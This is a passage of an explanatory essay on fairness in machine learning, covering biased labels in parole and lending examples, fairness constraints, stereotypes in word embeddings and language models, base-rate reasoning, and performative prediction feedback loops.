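| Flags 500 in each group | 85% | 100% | 70% | 85% |
| Flags 200 in each group | 85% | 70% | 100% | 85% |

The office cannot tell which story is true by testing its models on the files, because the files are identical in all three. Requiring statistical parity doesn't resolve this either, because two of the models satisfy it and have the same score on the files, yet one could be perfect while the other is wrong about 600 people. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the general point that true labels are difficult to learn from biased ones without further assumptions.

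Biased records can also make calibration misleading. If the office gives everyone in A a score of 50% and everyone in B 20%, the scores are calibrated on the files. But if B is under-recorded, its score should also be 50%. Zhang and colleagues prove more broadly that when labels are wrong at different rates in different groups, a score calibrated to the labels in every group will generally correspond to different true rates across groups. They also offer a training method that reduces the discrepancy, but it requires an estimate of how often the labels are wrong in each group.

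*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the construct space, which contains the qualities a decision-maker cares about, from the observed space, which contains the measurements. For example, a college might care about perseverance but can observe only an applicant's answers to a questionnaire. Nobody can see the construct space, so people have to make assumptions about it. The paper describes two common ones. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measurements are close to the real qualities. The second, "we're all equal", is that groups barely differ in the real qualities, so any large difference between their measurements is an error.

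Each assumption justifies a different kind of fairness. If the measurements are reliable, a decision-maker can be fair by treating people with similar measurements similarly. If the groups are equal, giving them similar results overall avoids passing on the distortion in the measurements. But a decision-maker who equalises results when the groups really differ will discriminate against the better-qualified group, because some of its members will lose out to less qualified people from the other group.

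### When a fairness constraint recovers the truth

If the groups really are equal and the records suggest otherwise, a fairness constraint might improve a model's true accuracy. Testing this requires true labels, which researchers seldom have, so Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) simulated them in *Unlocking Fairness*. In one experiment, they treated the reoffending recorded in the COMPAS data as the truth, sampled defendants so that the groups had equal reoffending rates, and then added bias to the labels. They trained ordinary models and fairer ones on the biased labels.

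The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary model when tested against the biased labels, but they were more accurate when tested against the original labels, and their advantage grew as the label bias increased. The researchers then repeated the test without making the groups equal. This time, the fairness constraint reduced accuracy when the label bias was small and improved it only when the bias was large enough. A fairness constraint can therefore improve accuracy even if the groups differ somewhat, as long as the records are biased enough.

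*ABCFair* (2024) also provides some evidence from real data. It tested fairness methods on a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels, training the models on the biased ones. Fairer models were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the unbiased ones. Methods that looked best on the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy did worse when judged by the unbiased labels. This is only one dataset, and the paper calls for more like it.

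In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that under certain conditions an equal opportunity constraint leads to exactly the right model. Equal opportunity is the part of equalised odds that requires equal false negative rates. In the parole example, suppose the features identify the 500 true reoffenders in each group but don't indicate which of B's 500 the police arrested. Only 40% of those 500 have a rearrest on file, so a model that minimises errors on the files flags nobody in B. Its predictions match the files 90% of the time and reality 75% of the time.

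Equal opportunity requires the model to flag the same share of recorded reoffenders in both groups. If it flags nobody in B, it must also miss every recorded reoffender in A, so it makes at least 700 errors on the files. If it flags all 500 people who actually reoffended in each group, it makes only 300 errors on the files, the fewest that the constraint allows, and is right about everybody. The accurate records in A have therefore helped correct the model's predictions in B.

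The choice of constraint matters. Equalised odds would rule out the correct model, because B's 300 unarrested reoffenders look like false positives in the files and A has none. Statistical parity works in this example, since the correct model flags half of each group, although Blum and Stangl describe it as inadequate for mislabelled data too. Parity fails if the 300 people are missing from the files altogether, because the correct model then flags 500 out of 1,000 people in A and 200 out of 700 in B, which appears to violate it. More generally, Favier and Calders (2024) report in *How to be Fair?* that if bias has removed people from data that originally satisfied parity, the correct labels never satisfy parity in the remaining data.

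The equal opportunity constraint is guaranteed to recover the best possible rule if B is at most a quarter of the population and that rule is wrong about less than a third of people. This holds however much of B's data is mislabelled or missing, short of all of it. But the proof assumes unlimited data, accurate records for A, and a best rule that flags the same share of each group and is equally accurate in both. It also assumes that, among B's reoffenders, a person's features don't affect whether their label is wrong.

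That last assumption is doubtful in policing. If the police patrol some of B's neighbourhoods and ignore others, the features may reveal which reoffenders get arrested. The office could then train a model that matches the records exactly. That model would find every recorded reoffender in both groups, so it would already satisfy equal opportunity, and the constraint would do nothing about the 300 people the model misses. Favier and Calders, whose results rest on a similar assumption, call it unrealistic for this sort of reason. The constraint also does harm if the records are accurate. In the version of the example where it recovered the truth, it would then lower the model's real accuracy from 90% to 85%.

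Researchers can also credit a fairness constraint with an accuracy gain that has a simpler cause. If a minority makes up a smaller share of the training data than of the population the model will serve, ordinary training optimizes the model for the wrong population. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) warns that a fairness constraint may then appear to improve accuracy, an effect it calls a "spurious free lunch". To isolate the constraint's effect, researchers would need to correct for the group sizes first and then measure what the constraint adds.

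A more cautious approach is to prepare for several possible sets of unbiased labels. In *Fair Learning with Biased Labels*, a poster at a symposium held with the machine learning conference ICML, Liou (2026) argues that measuring accuracy on biased labels confuses an observation with what it represents. Liou assumes that an unbiased set of labels exists and that noise has corrupted it at different rates in different groups. The method is minimax, meaning that it seeks the model with the best worst-case result across the possible sets of unbiased labels. The developer minimises the error on the records minus a correction with an exact formula, and needs only the biased data.

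The parole office can try the same idea by hand. Suppose it thinks that either B is under-recorded or the files are right. It could flag everyone with a rearrest on file, plus 150 of the 300 people in B whose status is in doubt. It would then be wrong about 150 people in either case, which guarantees an accuracy of 92.5%. Matching the files or flagging all 300 guarantees only 85%. But if the office also allows that A might be over-recorded, no model can guarantee more than the 85% it gets by matching the files. The best choice therefore depends on which possibilities the office considers. In experiments on partly synthetic data, the method in *Fair Learning with Biased Labels* improved both fairness and true accuracy compared with unconstrained training, but real records may not go wrong in the way the method assumes.

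### Can a presumption of label bias excuse any adjustment?

A critic of fairness constraints can reply that any model would score 100% if we declared the records wrong wherever the model disagrees with them. A campaigner who wants equal predictions can suppose that the police missed just enough people in one group, while someone who wants a larger gap can suppose the opposite. Wick and colleagues admit that their argument can appear to "beg the question", since they assume that the truth is fair and then find that fairness improves accuracy. They answer that the result wasn't guaranteed, because a model that guesses at random is also fair.

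Trusting the records is also an assumption, but pointing this out doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer a particular adjustment. A better reply is that people can state the assumption that the labels are biased precisely enough that it could be shown false.

Fogliato and colleagues calculate how many unarrested reoffenders it would take to overturn a finding, which lets critics judge whether that number is plausible. For simplicity, they assume that the records are accurate for Black defendants and that the police arrest nobody wrongly. COMPAS scores pass a standard test of calibration by race, but they would fail it if the police had missed 20 white reoffenders, all with a score of 8. In data from Pennsylvania, a risk score that the researchers built overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. It could be calibrated for actual offending if the police had missed 1,001 white reoffenders,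 or 6.9% of the true total.

Even if Black and white defendants really reoffended at the same rate, COMPAS's false positive and false negative rates would still differ between the two groups in ProPublica's data. Equal reoffending rates would require about 12% of white defendants to have reoffended without being recorded. By Fogliato and colleagues' formulas, the true false positive rate for white defendants would then be at most 29%, compared with 45% for Black defendants, and the true false negative rate would be at least 37%, compared with 28%. These limits hold whichever white defendants the records missed.

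Biased records can also contain evidence of how they became biased. Favier and Calders studied four combinations of bias and fairness, and in three of them the biased data must satisfy strict conditions, so the data can rule out some claims about the bias. Suppose someone claims that the police miss 60% of B's reoffenders at random. Then, apart from chance variation, no more than 40% of any type of person in B could have a rearrest on file. Yet the parole office's original model picked out 200 people in B of whom 160, or 80%, had one. That is far too many to be chance, so the claim is false. Its defender could still say that the police mostly miss reoffenders among the 800 people with low scores, but that is a narrower claim, and someone could check it.

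Some people who want to equalise results don't think the records are wrong. Friedler and colleagues note that "we're all equal" can also mean that groups do differ, but decision-makers should disregard differences people could not control, such as the quality of their local school. This is a view about justice, so no survey could refute it. It may justify adjusting a model, but it gives no reason to think the adjusted model is more accurate.

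### Evidence from outside the records

Surveys can reveal crimes that never led to an arrest. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) estimates offending from American surveys of crime victims and of drug use. It divides the number of arrests in a group by the share of the group's crimes that lead to arrest. If surveys suggested that the police catch 40% of B's reoffenders, the 200 arrests in B would imply 500 reoffenders, while a share of 50% would imply 400. Such surveys give totals without names, so the office could learn that B's reoffending is under-recorded without knowing whose labels to change.

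Police reports of crimes, whether or not they led to an arrest, are another source. Developers often treat arrests for violent crimes as a more reliable label than arrests in general. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined that belief by comparing how likely white and Black violent offenders were to be arrested. The paper also discusses the difficulty of using the same reports to correct arrest records. Crimes that nobody reports to the police would be missing from both.

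An audit can test the judges when labels record a judgement. If employers respond differently to applications that differ only in the name, past hiring decisions at similar employers are probably biased in the same direction. An audit can show the direction and rough size of the bias, but not which rejected applicants would have done well.

The best evidence is a more direct measurement of the same people, like the blood tests in the health study. Randomly assigning decision-makers can also help, because it separates the effect of the person's characteristics from the effect of the decision-maker's. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors. Their records of care therefore depended on which doctor they saw as well as on how ill they were.

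Random assignment can also reveal some of the outcomes missing from a bank's records. Suppose applicants go to whichever loan officer is free, so that their assignment is close to random. Out of every 100 applicants, a strict officer lends to 60, of whom 54 repay, and a lenient one lends to 80, of whom 70 repay. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, then 16 of the 20 extra borrowers repaid, so the strict officer was turning away people with an 80% chance of repaying. The repayment rate for all applicants must now lie between 70% and 90%, a much narrower range than the 54% to 94% based on the strict officer's records alone. The bank could learn about the 20 applicants both officers refuse only by lending to some of them.

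## Can a prediction be accurate and still wrongly biased?

Correcting the records would not end every complaint of bias. Even if all the labels are true and a model predicts them well, it may have learned that most nurses are women and most mechanics are men. Some people would call that a bias and want it removed, while others would say the model has only learned a fact.

### Facts and prejudices in word vectors

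A word embedding gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that a program computes from the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures this similarity, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, a paper that appeared in the journal *Science* in 2017, looked for human associations in such vectors. An earlier draft, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, describes the method. They took ready-made vectors for 2.2 million words, which a program called GloVe had derived from about 840 billion words of web text. For each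 of 50 occupations, they compared the word's closeness to eight female words, such as "woman" and "daughter", with its closeness to eight male ones:

association = (average cosine with female words − average cosine with male words) / standard deviation of all 16 cosines

If "nurse" had an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the female words and 0.30 with the male words, and the standard deviation were 0.06, its association would be about 1.7. A word equally close to both sets would score zero.

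The researchers then compared these scores with the percentage of women in each occupation, according to 2015 American labour statistics. Nobody had given GloVe any employment or census figures, but the correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that the points lay exactly on a straight line. For first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Tracy, the correlation with the percentage of women among people with each name in census data was 0.84.

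The same vectors also contained prejudices. Names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words, such as "love" and "peace", than names common among Black Americans were. This association can't be accurate in the way the occupational one is, because there is no statistic for how pleasant a name really is. Defending the vectors as a picture of the labour market therefore doesn't justify this association.

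Even the occupational associations may reflect opinion more than employment. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues found that women's share of each occupation explained 46% of the variation in the gender associations of vectors trained on Google News. When the regression also included online workers' ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job seemed, the ratings predicted the associations, but women's actual share was no longer a significant predictor. For 62 British occupations, *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of only 0.57 between gender associations and official statistics.

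Predictions can also contain large errors despite a high correlation. If three occupations are 20%, 50% and 80% female, and an image generator draws women 0%, 50% and 100% of the time, the correlation is perfect but two of the three figures are wrong by 20 percentage points. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that real image generators exaggerated existing gender imbalances, even though the share of men in their images had a correlation of 0.87 with the share in American jobs. Women are 48% of American scientists, but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the images that *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) examined. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found a similar exaggeration when language models invented workers in 41 occupations.

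Errors can also run the other way. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked successive versions of OLMo 3, an open language model, to write stories about workers whose gender the prompt left out. Except in the most male-dominated jobs, the model made a larger share of the workers women than labour figures would suggest. Each stage of post-training strengthened the tendency, and after the last one the odds of a female worker were 3.14 times those in the base model. At that ratio, a job that the base model gave to women half the time would go to women about three-quarters of the time. Anyone who wants the output to match the workforce can object to any of these distortions on grounds of accuracy alone.

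### The bias dilemma

Cases where the model is right are harder. *The Bias Dilemma* (Deery and Bailey, 2022) distinguishes descriptive accuracy (representing things as they are) from normative correctness (reflecting how they ought to be). We expect a camera to be descriptively accurate. Deery and Bailey imagine one, the iBlur, that blurs anything immoral, so a photograph of a robbery would hide the robber's face and be useless to the police.

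A language model can be descriptively accurate and still be normatively incorrect. One well-known embedding completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Deery and Bailey say its developers face a dilemma. If they keep the association, products that use the embedding may spread it to more people, who then repeat it in text that the next model learns from. If they remove the association, the model describes people's use of language less accurately, and researchers lose evidence of sexism that they could have used to fight it.

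In this argument, "accurate" means accurate about language. A model can reproduce exactly how people write about women even when what they write is false. Removing the homemaker analogy would make the embedding a less accurate record of newspaper prose, but it would not hide any truth about what women can do. The argument is stronger for the associations that Caliskan and colleagues found to match employment figures, because erasing those could also lose information about the world.

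Developers can often avoid the choice. If the model was inaccurate to begin with, they can fix it without giving anything up. Deery and Bailey doubt, for instance, that search engines are accurate enough for the dilemma to arise, because companies' own priorities and skilled outsiders both influence the results. Developers can also leave the associations in the model and control what a product does with them, as orchestras do with a jury's prejudices when they audition musicians behind a screen. Narayanan gives similar advice in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, which is to treat biases as part of the language and decide explicitly which are acceptable. (Whether developers can erase an association from inside a model without damaging the rest is a separate, technical question.)

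The task often determines what the output should be. If someone says that a wife should be as obedient as a slave, a speech recogniser has to transcribe the sentence. Deaf viewers of a political speech likewise need captions of what the politician said. But if someone asks a chatbot how obedient a wife should be, it has no reason to give that sentence as its answer. Refusing to say it does not make the chatbot less accurate, because the question was not about how people talk.

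Removing a bias can make a translation more accurate. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she". Deery and Bailey gave Google Translate a Turkish passage in which a speaker asks whether the listener has met John's brother and adds that he is a nurse. The English version read "She is a nurse." Most nurses are women, but the passage was about a man, and a translator that used the word "brother" properly would not have needed the statistic.

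Google's image search for "CEO" is a difficult example. In 2018, women ran 5% of the 500 largest American companies, and Google had changed the search to show a higher proportion of women. If the earlier results had been accurate, the change would have hidden a real disparity from anyone who used the pictures to learn about it, but helped girls imagine themselves in the job. A search engine could print the true figure beside a more varied set of pictures, but this works only where there is room for an explanation.

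### Base rates and the individual

Philosophers have discussed the same conflict in people for longer than in AI systems. Jussim et al. (2018), in *Unasked Questions*, describe stereotype accuracy as one of the largest and most replicable effects in social psychology, though they add that not all stereotypes are accurate. If many are accurate, it seems a person who wants true beliefs should use them.

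The statistical argument for using base rates is strong. Gendler (2011) borrows an example from a handbook for CIA analysts in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*. A pilot reports that a Cambodian fighter attacked a reconnaissance plane. In tests, the pilot identifies fighters correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and the rest are Cambodian. Of every 100 fighters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. The chance that the attacker was Cambodian is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. Most people who hear the example say more than 50%, because they ignore the base rate.

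Gendler then turns to the historian John Hope Franklin, the first Black member of the Cosmos Club in Washington. In 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, Franklin hosted a dinner there, and a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Nearly all the club's attendants were Black, and very few of its members were. The woman had plainly done something wrong, but Gendler observes she does not seem to have ignored a base rate.

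Gendler draws what she calls the sad conclusion from such cases, which is that a society structured by race seems to make it "impossible to be both rational and equitable". People who reject racism can avoid learning true base rates about race, which is irrational, or they can learn them and suffer for it in other ways. In one experiment, white participants did worse on a test of mental control after talking to a Black experimenter than after talking to a white one, and the effect was larger in those who more readily associated Black people with negative words. Gendler attributes this to the effort they had used up in suppressing the association.

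*Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* (2017) replies that a person can store such information without it becoming active, and can arrange their surroundings so that nothing triggers it. Evidentialists, who hold that only evidence bears on what someone ought to believe, reply differently. They agree with Gendler that ignoring a true base rate is a mistake, but they also count the rest of the evidence. Franklin pointed out that all the attendants wore uniforms, and he was wearing a suit. Suppose that 30 of every 32 Black men in the lobby were staff, and that one attendant in a hundred might be out of uniform. Among those in suits, there would then be 0.3 attendants for every 2 members. The chance that Franklin worked there would be about 13%, so the woman's guess was poor even on statistical grounds.

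This is one way a true stereotype can lead to a false judgement. Trakas (2025) explains in *Introduction to the book symposium* that the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot holds that applying a true stereotype does not always make a judgement about a person more accurate, because that depends on several factors.

Gendler's argument has two parts, and only the first applies to machines. A model without access to an informative base rate may predict less well, as an analyst would. The second part concerns the mental strain of suppressing an association, which software does not experience. If the aim is to use a base rate without that strain, a program that combines it with everything else on file may be better suited than a person.

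### Spayed Dalmatians

A belief can also match the statistics and still mislead. *Beyond accuracy* (Munton, 2019) distinguishes a generalisation's accuracy from its projectability, which is how far one can extend it to unobserved cases. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* gives the example of a woman who wonders whether to have her Dalmatian spayed. Her friend finds figures showing that a high proportion of Dalmatians are infertile, and tells her not to bother. The figures are correct, but those dogs are infertile because their owners had them spayed.

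Munton thinks that people attach to every statistic some idea of the circumstances in which it would still hold, usually without noticing. Women make up roughly 20% of American students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Someone who takes this to show how many women would choose these subjects if nobody discouraged them makes the same mistake as the Dalmatian owner's friend, even though the 20% figure is accurate.

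An evidentialist can accept all of this. The friend had a false belief about why Dalmatians are infertile, and better evidence would have corrected it. Munton herself calls the flaw epistemic and finds it in generalisations that have nothing to do with people. So her argument doesn't show that evidence can support a belief that would be wrong to hold. It also doesn't count against predictions about cases like those in the statistics. A vet who has to guess whether an adult Dalmatian from the same population can have puppies is right to use the figures.

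For the same reason, Munton's criticism usually applies to the person who reads a model's output. A rearrest score of 80% describes people whom the office released on the usual terms. It may be of little use for predicting what would happen if the office found them housing, so it doesn't justify an officer's conclusion that they are dangerous regardless of circumstances. The criticism applies to the output itself only when someone uses the model in changed circumstances. Its accuracy then falls, and a test on new cases can reveal the problem.

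### Does a belief need more evidence when a mistake would hurt?

Franklin was wearing a suit, which makes his case easier than some others. Deery and Bailey quote the philosopher Rima Basu on a setting where past discrimination has made skin colour a very good sign that someone works there. Suppose that nine in ten Black men at a reception are staff, and that nobody wears a uniform. On that evidence, a given Black man there is 90% likely to be on the staff, but it still seems wrong to assume that he is.

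One explanation is moral encroachment, the view that a belief needs more evidence when its moral stakes are higher (Marley 2023, *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?*). The parole office reasoned this way about actions when it set its threshold at 90% because a wrong flag was nine times as bad as a missed rearrest, and moral encroachment extends the reasoning to beliefs. A 90% probability might be enough to conclude that a man at the reception is right-handed, but not that he is a waiter, because mistaking him for a waiter would repeat an insult he has probably met before. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that relying on a generalisation about a demographic group can be unjustified even when it makes the conclusion very probable, since members of the group bear most of the risk of error.

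The evidentialist replies that the risk of insulting the man is a reason to act differently, not a reason to put the probability below 90%. A guest can believe that the man is probably a waiter, recognize that he may well not be, and ask him how he knows the hosts. If the risk of insult required the guest to lower the estimate, two people with the same evidence should reach different estimates merely because one of them would cause more offence by being wrong.

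Some versions of moral encroachment are harder to answer in this way. Sarah Moss applies the idea to opinions about probabilities as well as outright beliefs, so retreating from "he is a waiter" to "he is probably a waiter" may not be enough. Marley objects that Moss and others take the quality of the statistical evidence for granted and look for the fault in the moral circumstances, when they should first ask how reliable the generalisation is. This objection works well for racial profiling, where the generalisations are often poor, but it doesn't help with the reception example, where the nine-in-ten figure is true by assumption.

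Whether or not moral encroachment holds for people's beliefs, it hardly applies to a model's score. A score of 90% is a probability, and how bad a mistake would be does not affect whether that probability is calibrated. The stakes matter when someone sets a threshold for the score or concludes from it that a particular man will reoffend. Moral encroachment is therefore an objection to beliefs and decisions, and evidentialists dispute only the part about beliefs.

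### A thousand spectators and a hundred tickets

Another objection is that judging people by the groups they belong to is unjust, however accurate the result. Webster (2021) discusses the standard legal example. There are 1,000 spectators in a stadium, but the organisers sold only 100 tickets. If the organisers sue a spectator at random, the chance that the person got in without paying is 90%. That is far above the "more likely than not" standard that a civil claim normally has to meet, yet most people think a court should not hold the spectator liable on this evidence.

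Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence is sufficient for a verdict. A natural argument for that view is that all evidence works by generalisation. A court that believes an eyewitness relies on how often such witnesses are right, as the analysts did with the pilot. If a witness who is right 90% of the time is good enough, it is hard to see why a 90% probability based on ticket sales is not.

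The measures from the parole example show one difference between the ticket figures and a witness's testimony. If the court held every spectator liable, 90% of its verdicts would be correct, which is a positive predictive value of 90%. But the false positive rate would be 100%, because the ticket figures count equally against all 100 people who paid. A witness who saw some spectators climb the fence would give the people who paid a chance of being cleared. So part of the objection is about missing information, like the earlier complaint against a model that gave everyone in group A a score of 50%. It applies whenever a model doesn't use available facts that would tell people apart.

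Adding more facts still leaves the individual in a group, but a smaller one each time, until "the group as a whole has disappeared", in Munton's words, quoted by Hear This Idea. Someone who still objects to a prediction made from hundreds of relevant facts about a person has to explain what else could count as judging that person individually. It is easier to object to how the prediction is used. Few people would mind if the stadium used the 90% figure to decide how many inspectors to hire.

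The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* gives the example of a judge who mistook a Black defence lawyer, who was wearing a suit, for a defendant and berated him. Perhaps most Black people who entered that courtroom were defendants. The institute argues that the harm is the same whether the judge relied on a stereotype or on correct figures, because it comes from the "accumulated insults and indignations caused by racial presumptions". An evidentialist can agree and add that the outburst caused the harm, since a judge with the same estimate could have politely asked the man who he was.

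In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen applies a similar idea to automated decisions. A system that uses height to predict skill at basketball will accurately give men higher scores than women. Thomsen argues that when a system disadvantages a group in this indirect way, it is morally bad because of the harm it causes. Criteria that require equal results or equal accuracy can't explain the wrong, he thinks, because one can satisfy them by making some people worse off and nobody better off. On this account an accurate score is not wrong in itself, and a score that may be wrong when it leads to a longer prison sentence may be harmless when it leads to an offer of help.

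One difficulty is that many decisions only shift harm from one person to another. If a bank has a fixed sum to lend, refusing one applicant means accepting another. Thomsen answers that the same refusal does more damage to people and groups who are more vulnerable. That gives a reason to change who gets the loans, but it does not make the repayment predictions less accurate.

### Predictions that change what they predict

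Predictions often affect the outcomes they predict, unlike in the cases so far. Suppose a bank judges that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, and the applicant defaults. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome.

Ordinary measures of accuracy assume that the outcomes stay the same whichever model people use. If predictions are performative, the outcomes depend on the model. Write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the people and outcomes that result from using it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the outcomes it brings about:

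PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model produced, so a developer who retrains it on that data gets the same model back.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and their formulas also apply to loans. Suppose there are two types of applicant. At the bank's standard interest rate, 60% of the first type and 40% of the second default. The bank sets interest rates based on its predictions, so each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50% moves the true default rate 0.3 points in the same direction. The bank starts by predicting 50% for everyone, and after each round it changes its prediction for each type to the default rate it just observed.

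| Round | Predicted, first type | Actual, first type | Predicted, second type | Actual, second type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 63% | 40% | 37% |
| 3 | 63% | 63.9% | 37% | 36.1% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 64.2% | 36.1% | 35.8% |
| Eventually | 64.3% | 64.3% | 35.7% | 35.7% |

The predictions end up exactly right on average, but by then the bank's own interest rates have widened the gap between the two types from 20 points to almost 29. If μ is the original distance from 50% (0.1) and ε is the strength of the feedback (0.3), the distance settles at μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles like this if the loss function is suitably curved and smooth and outcomes are not too sensitive to the model, but otherwise it may never settle.

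The performatively optimal model is worse for the applicants. Its prediction differs from 50% by μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.25, so it predicts that 75% of the first type will default. The resulting interest rates raise the actual default rate to 67.5%. The prediction is still too high, but its average squared loss is 0.225, compared with 0.230 for the stable model, because outcomes are easier to predict when more people have the same one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) observes that stable models can be far from optimal by this measure, and offers methods for minimising performative risk directly. In the loan example, a bank that did so would exaggerate the difference between the groups and make more people of the first type default.

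The feedback in the table only enlarges an existing difference, but a prediction can also create one if the response to it is sharper. Suppose that groups A and B are identical, and that 20% of either group default if they pay 5% interest, but 40% default if they pay 15%. The bank charges 15% to any group whose predicted default rate is above 30%, and 5% otherwise. If prejudice leads it to predict 20% for A and 40% for B, both predictions come true. Predictions of 40% for A and 20% for B, or of 20% for both, would also have come true.

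An auditor who compared the bank's predictions with what happened would find no error in any of these models, so the comparison can't show that the bank was right about B. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) states more generally that the data a stable model produces can't refute the claim that the model is the best one. The paper also proves that a model that passes a version of multicalibration on the outcomes it induces is approximately stable for standard losses such as squared error. Checking many overlapping groups after deployment therefore doesn't solve the problem.

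The bank has also made the mistake Munton describes. "Forty per cent of group B default" is an accurate statistic, but it holds only for people who pay 15% interest, just as "Dalmatians are infertile" holds only for Dalmatians that have been spayed. An evidentialist should want to know what B's default rate would be at 5%, and the bank's records contain no evidence about that.

### Where the police look

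Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. Thomsen notes that its forecasts can confirm themselves even if they have no effect on crime, because uneven patrols produce uneven records. Suppose that two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences a month, and that each patrol discovers five offences wherever it goes. For some historical reason, 60% of the offences in the files come from North. The software forecasts the same share for next month, so the police send six of their ten patrols to North and four to South. They record 30 offences in North and 20 in South, and the forecast of 60% is exactly right. Every recorded offence took place, and the same thing will happen every month. If the police instead sent all ten patrols to the district with the higher forecast, they would record 50 offences in North and none in South, and the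 new data would train the software to predict no crime in South.

Sentencing can create a feedback loop by changing people's conduct as well as their records. Deery and Bailey note that a longer sentence often leads to a higher risk score later on. If a risk score contributed to the longer sentence, and that sentence made it harder for the person to find work and stay out of trouble, the later score may be accurate partly because of the earlier one.

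Feedback can also make a good forecast look bad. Perdomo and colleagues point out that patrols may deter crime. If the software correctly predicts that a district will have 100 burglaries without extra patrols, and extra patrols then prevent 40, the forecast will appear to have been 40 too high. A low accuracy score after deployment is therefore no more conclusive than a high one, unless someone can separate out the effect of the response to the prediction.

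The bank could do this by choosing some applicants from group B at random and charging them 5%. If only 20% of them defaulted, it would know that its interest rate had caused the difference between the groups. The police could send a few patrols to randomly chosen districts, and in the example each patrol would find five offences in either place. Data from before the model was used can also help, but only if the people making the decisions then were not already acting on the same expectations. If loan officers had always charged group B more, the bank would find the 40% default rate in its oldest files too.

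## What counts as the truth for a language model?

A bank knows which outcome its model is supposed to predict, even if it misreads its own records, but a language model has no single outcome of that kind. Some people complain that chatbots and image generators repeat stereotypes, and others that they hide real differences between groups. In either case, whether the output is false depends on what one compares it with.

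### One occupation, three standards

A language model's output could be compared with its training text, with the facts of the world, or with what the user asked for. Suppose that 40% of a country's beekeepers are women, but in the training text, which includes many old books, 15% are. A publisher asks for 1,000 children's stories about beekeepers and wants women in half of them. Three models write the stories.

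| Share of stories with a woman | Gap from the text (15%) | Gap from the facts (40%) | Gap from the request (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 points | 25 points | 35 points |
| 40% | 25 points | 0 points | 10 points |
| 50% | 35 points | 10 points | 0 points |

Each model meets one standard and misses the other two. A different request would change the last column. Someone who wants a realistic sample of beekeepers wants 40% women, and someone who wants stories set in a medieval monastery probably wants none.

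The first stage of training uses only the text. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word that follows. Suppose the next word in a sentence about a beekeeper is "her" 15% of the time and "his" otherwise, though 40% of beekeepers are women. A model that gives "her" a probability of 15% has an average loss of 0.42, while one that gives it 40% has a loss of 0.57. Because training reduces the loss, it pushes the model to match the text even where the text misrepresents the world.

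The same model may still answer "40%" when a user asks what share of beekeepers are women, because a page in its training text gives that figure. Stating a statistic and writing a story are different tasks, and a model can be accurate at one but not the other.

### Does harmful bias follow from the design?

The position paper *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) argues that nobody can remove harmful bias from systems built as large language models. *Computational Linguistics* accepted the paper in 2025.

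1. A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of words, and its quality is how closely it approximates the distribution of human text.
2. To approximate that text well, a model has to capture the hidden structure behind it. This includes grammar and everyday physics, but also the prejudices of the people who wrote the text.
3. Some of the associations it learns are true by definition, some are facts that anyone may use, and some are associations that it would be wrong to act on.
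4. All of them reach the model as patterns in how words occur together, so it has no principled way to tell them apart.
5. Later training changes the model's behaviour without supplying the missing distinction, so harmful associations survive and can resurface elsewhere.

Resnik uses the word "nurse" as an example. A nurse is, by definition, a healthcare worker. A nurse is likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true and is harmless to use. A nurse is also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress at a party is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. "Nurse" often appears near "hospital" because of its meaning and near "she" because of how society divides up work, but the training objective treats both patterns as frequencies.

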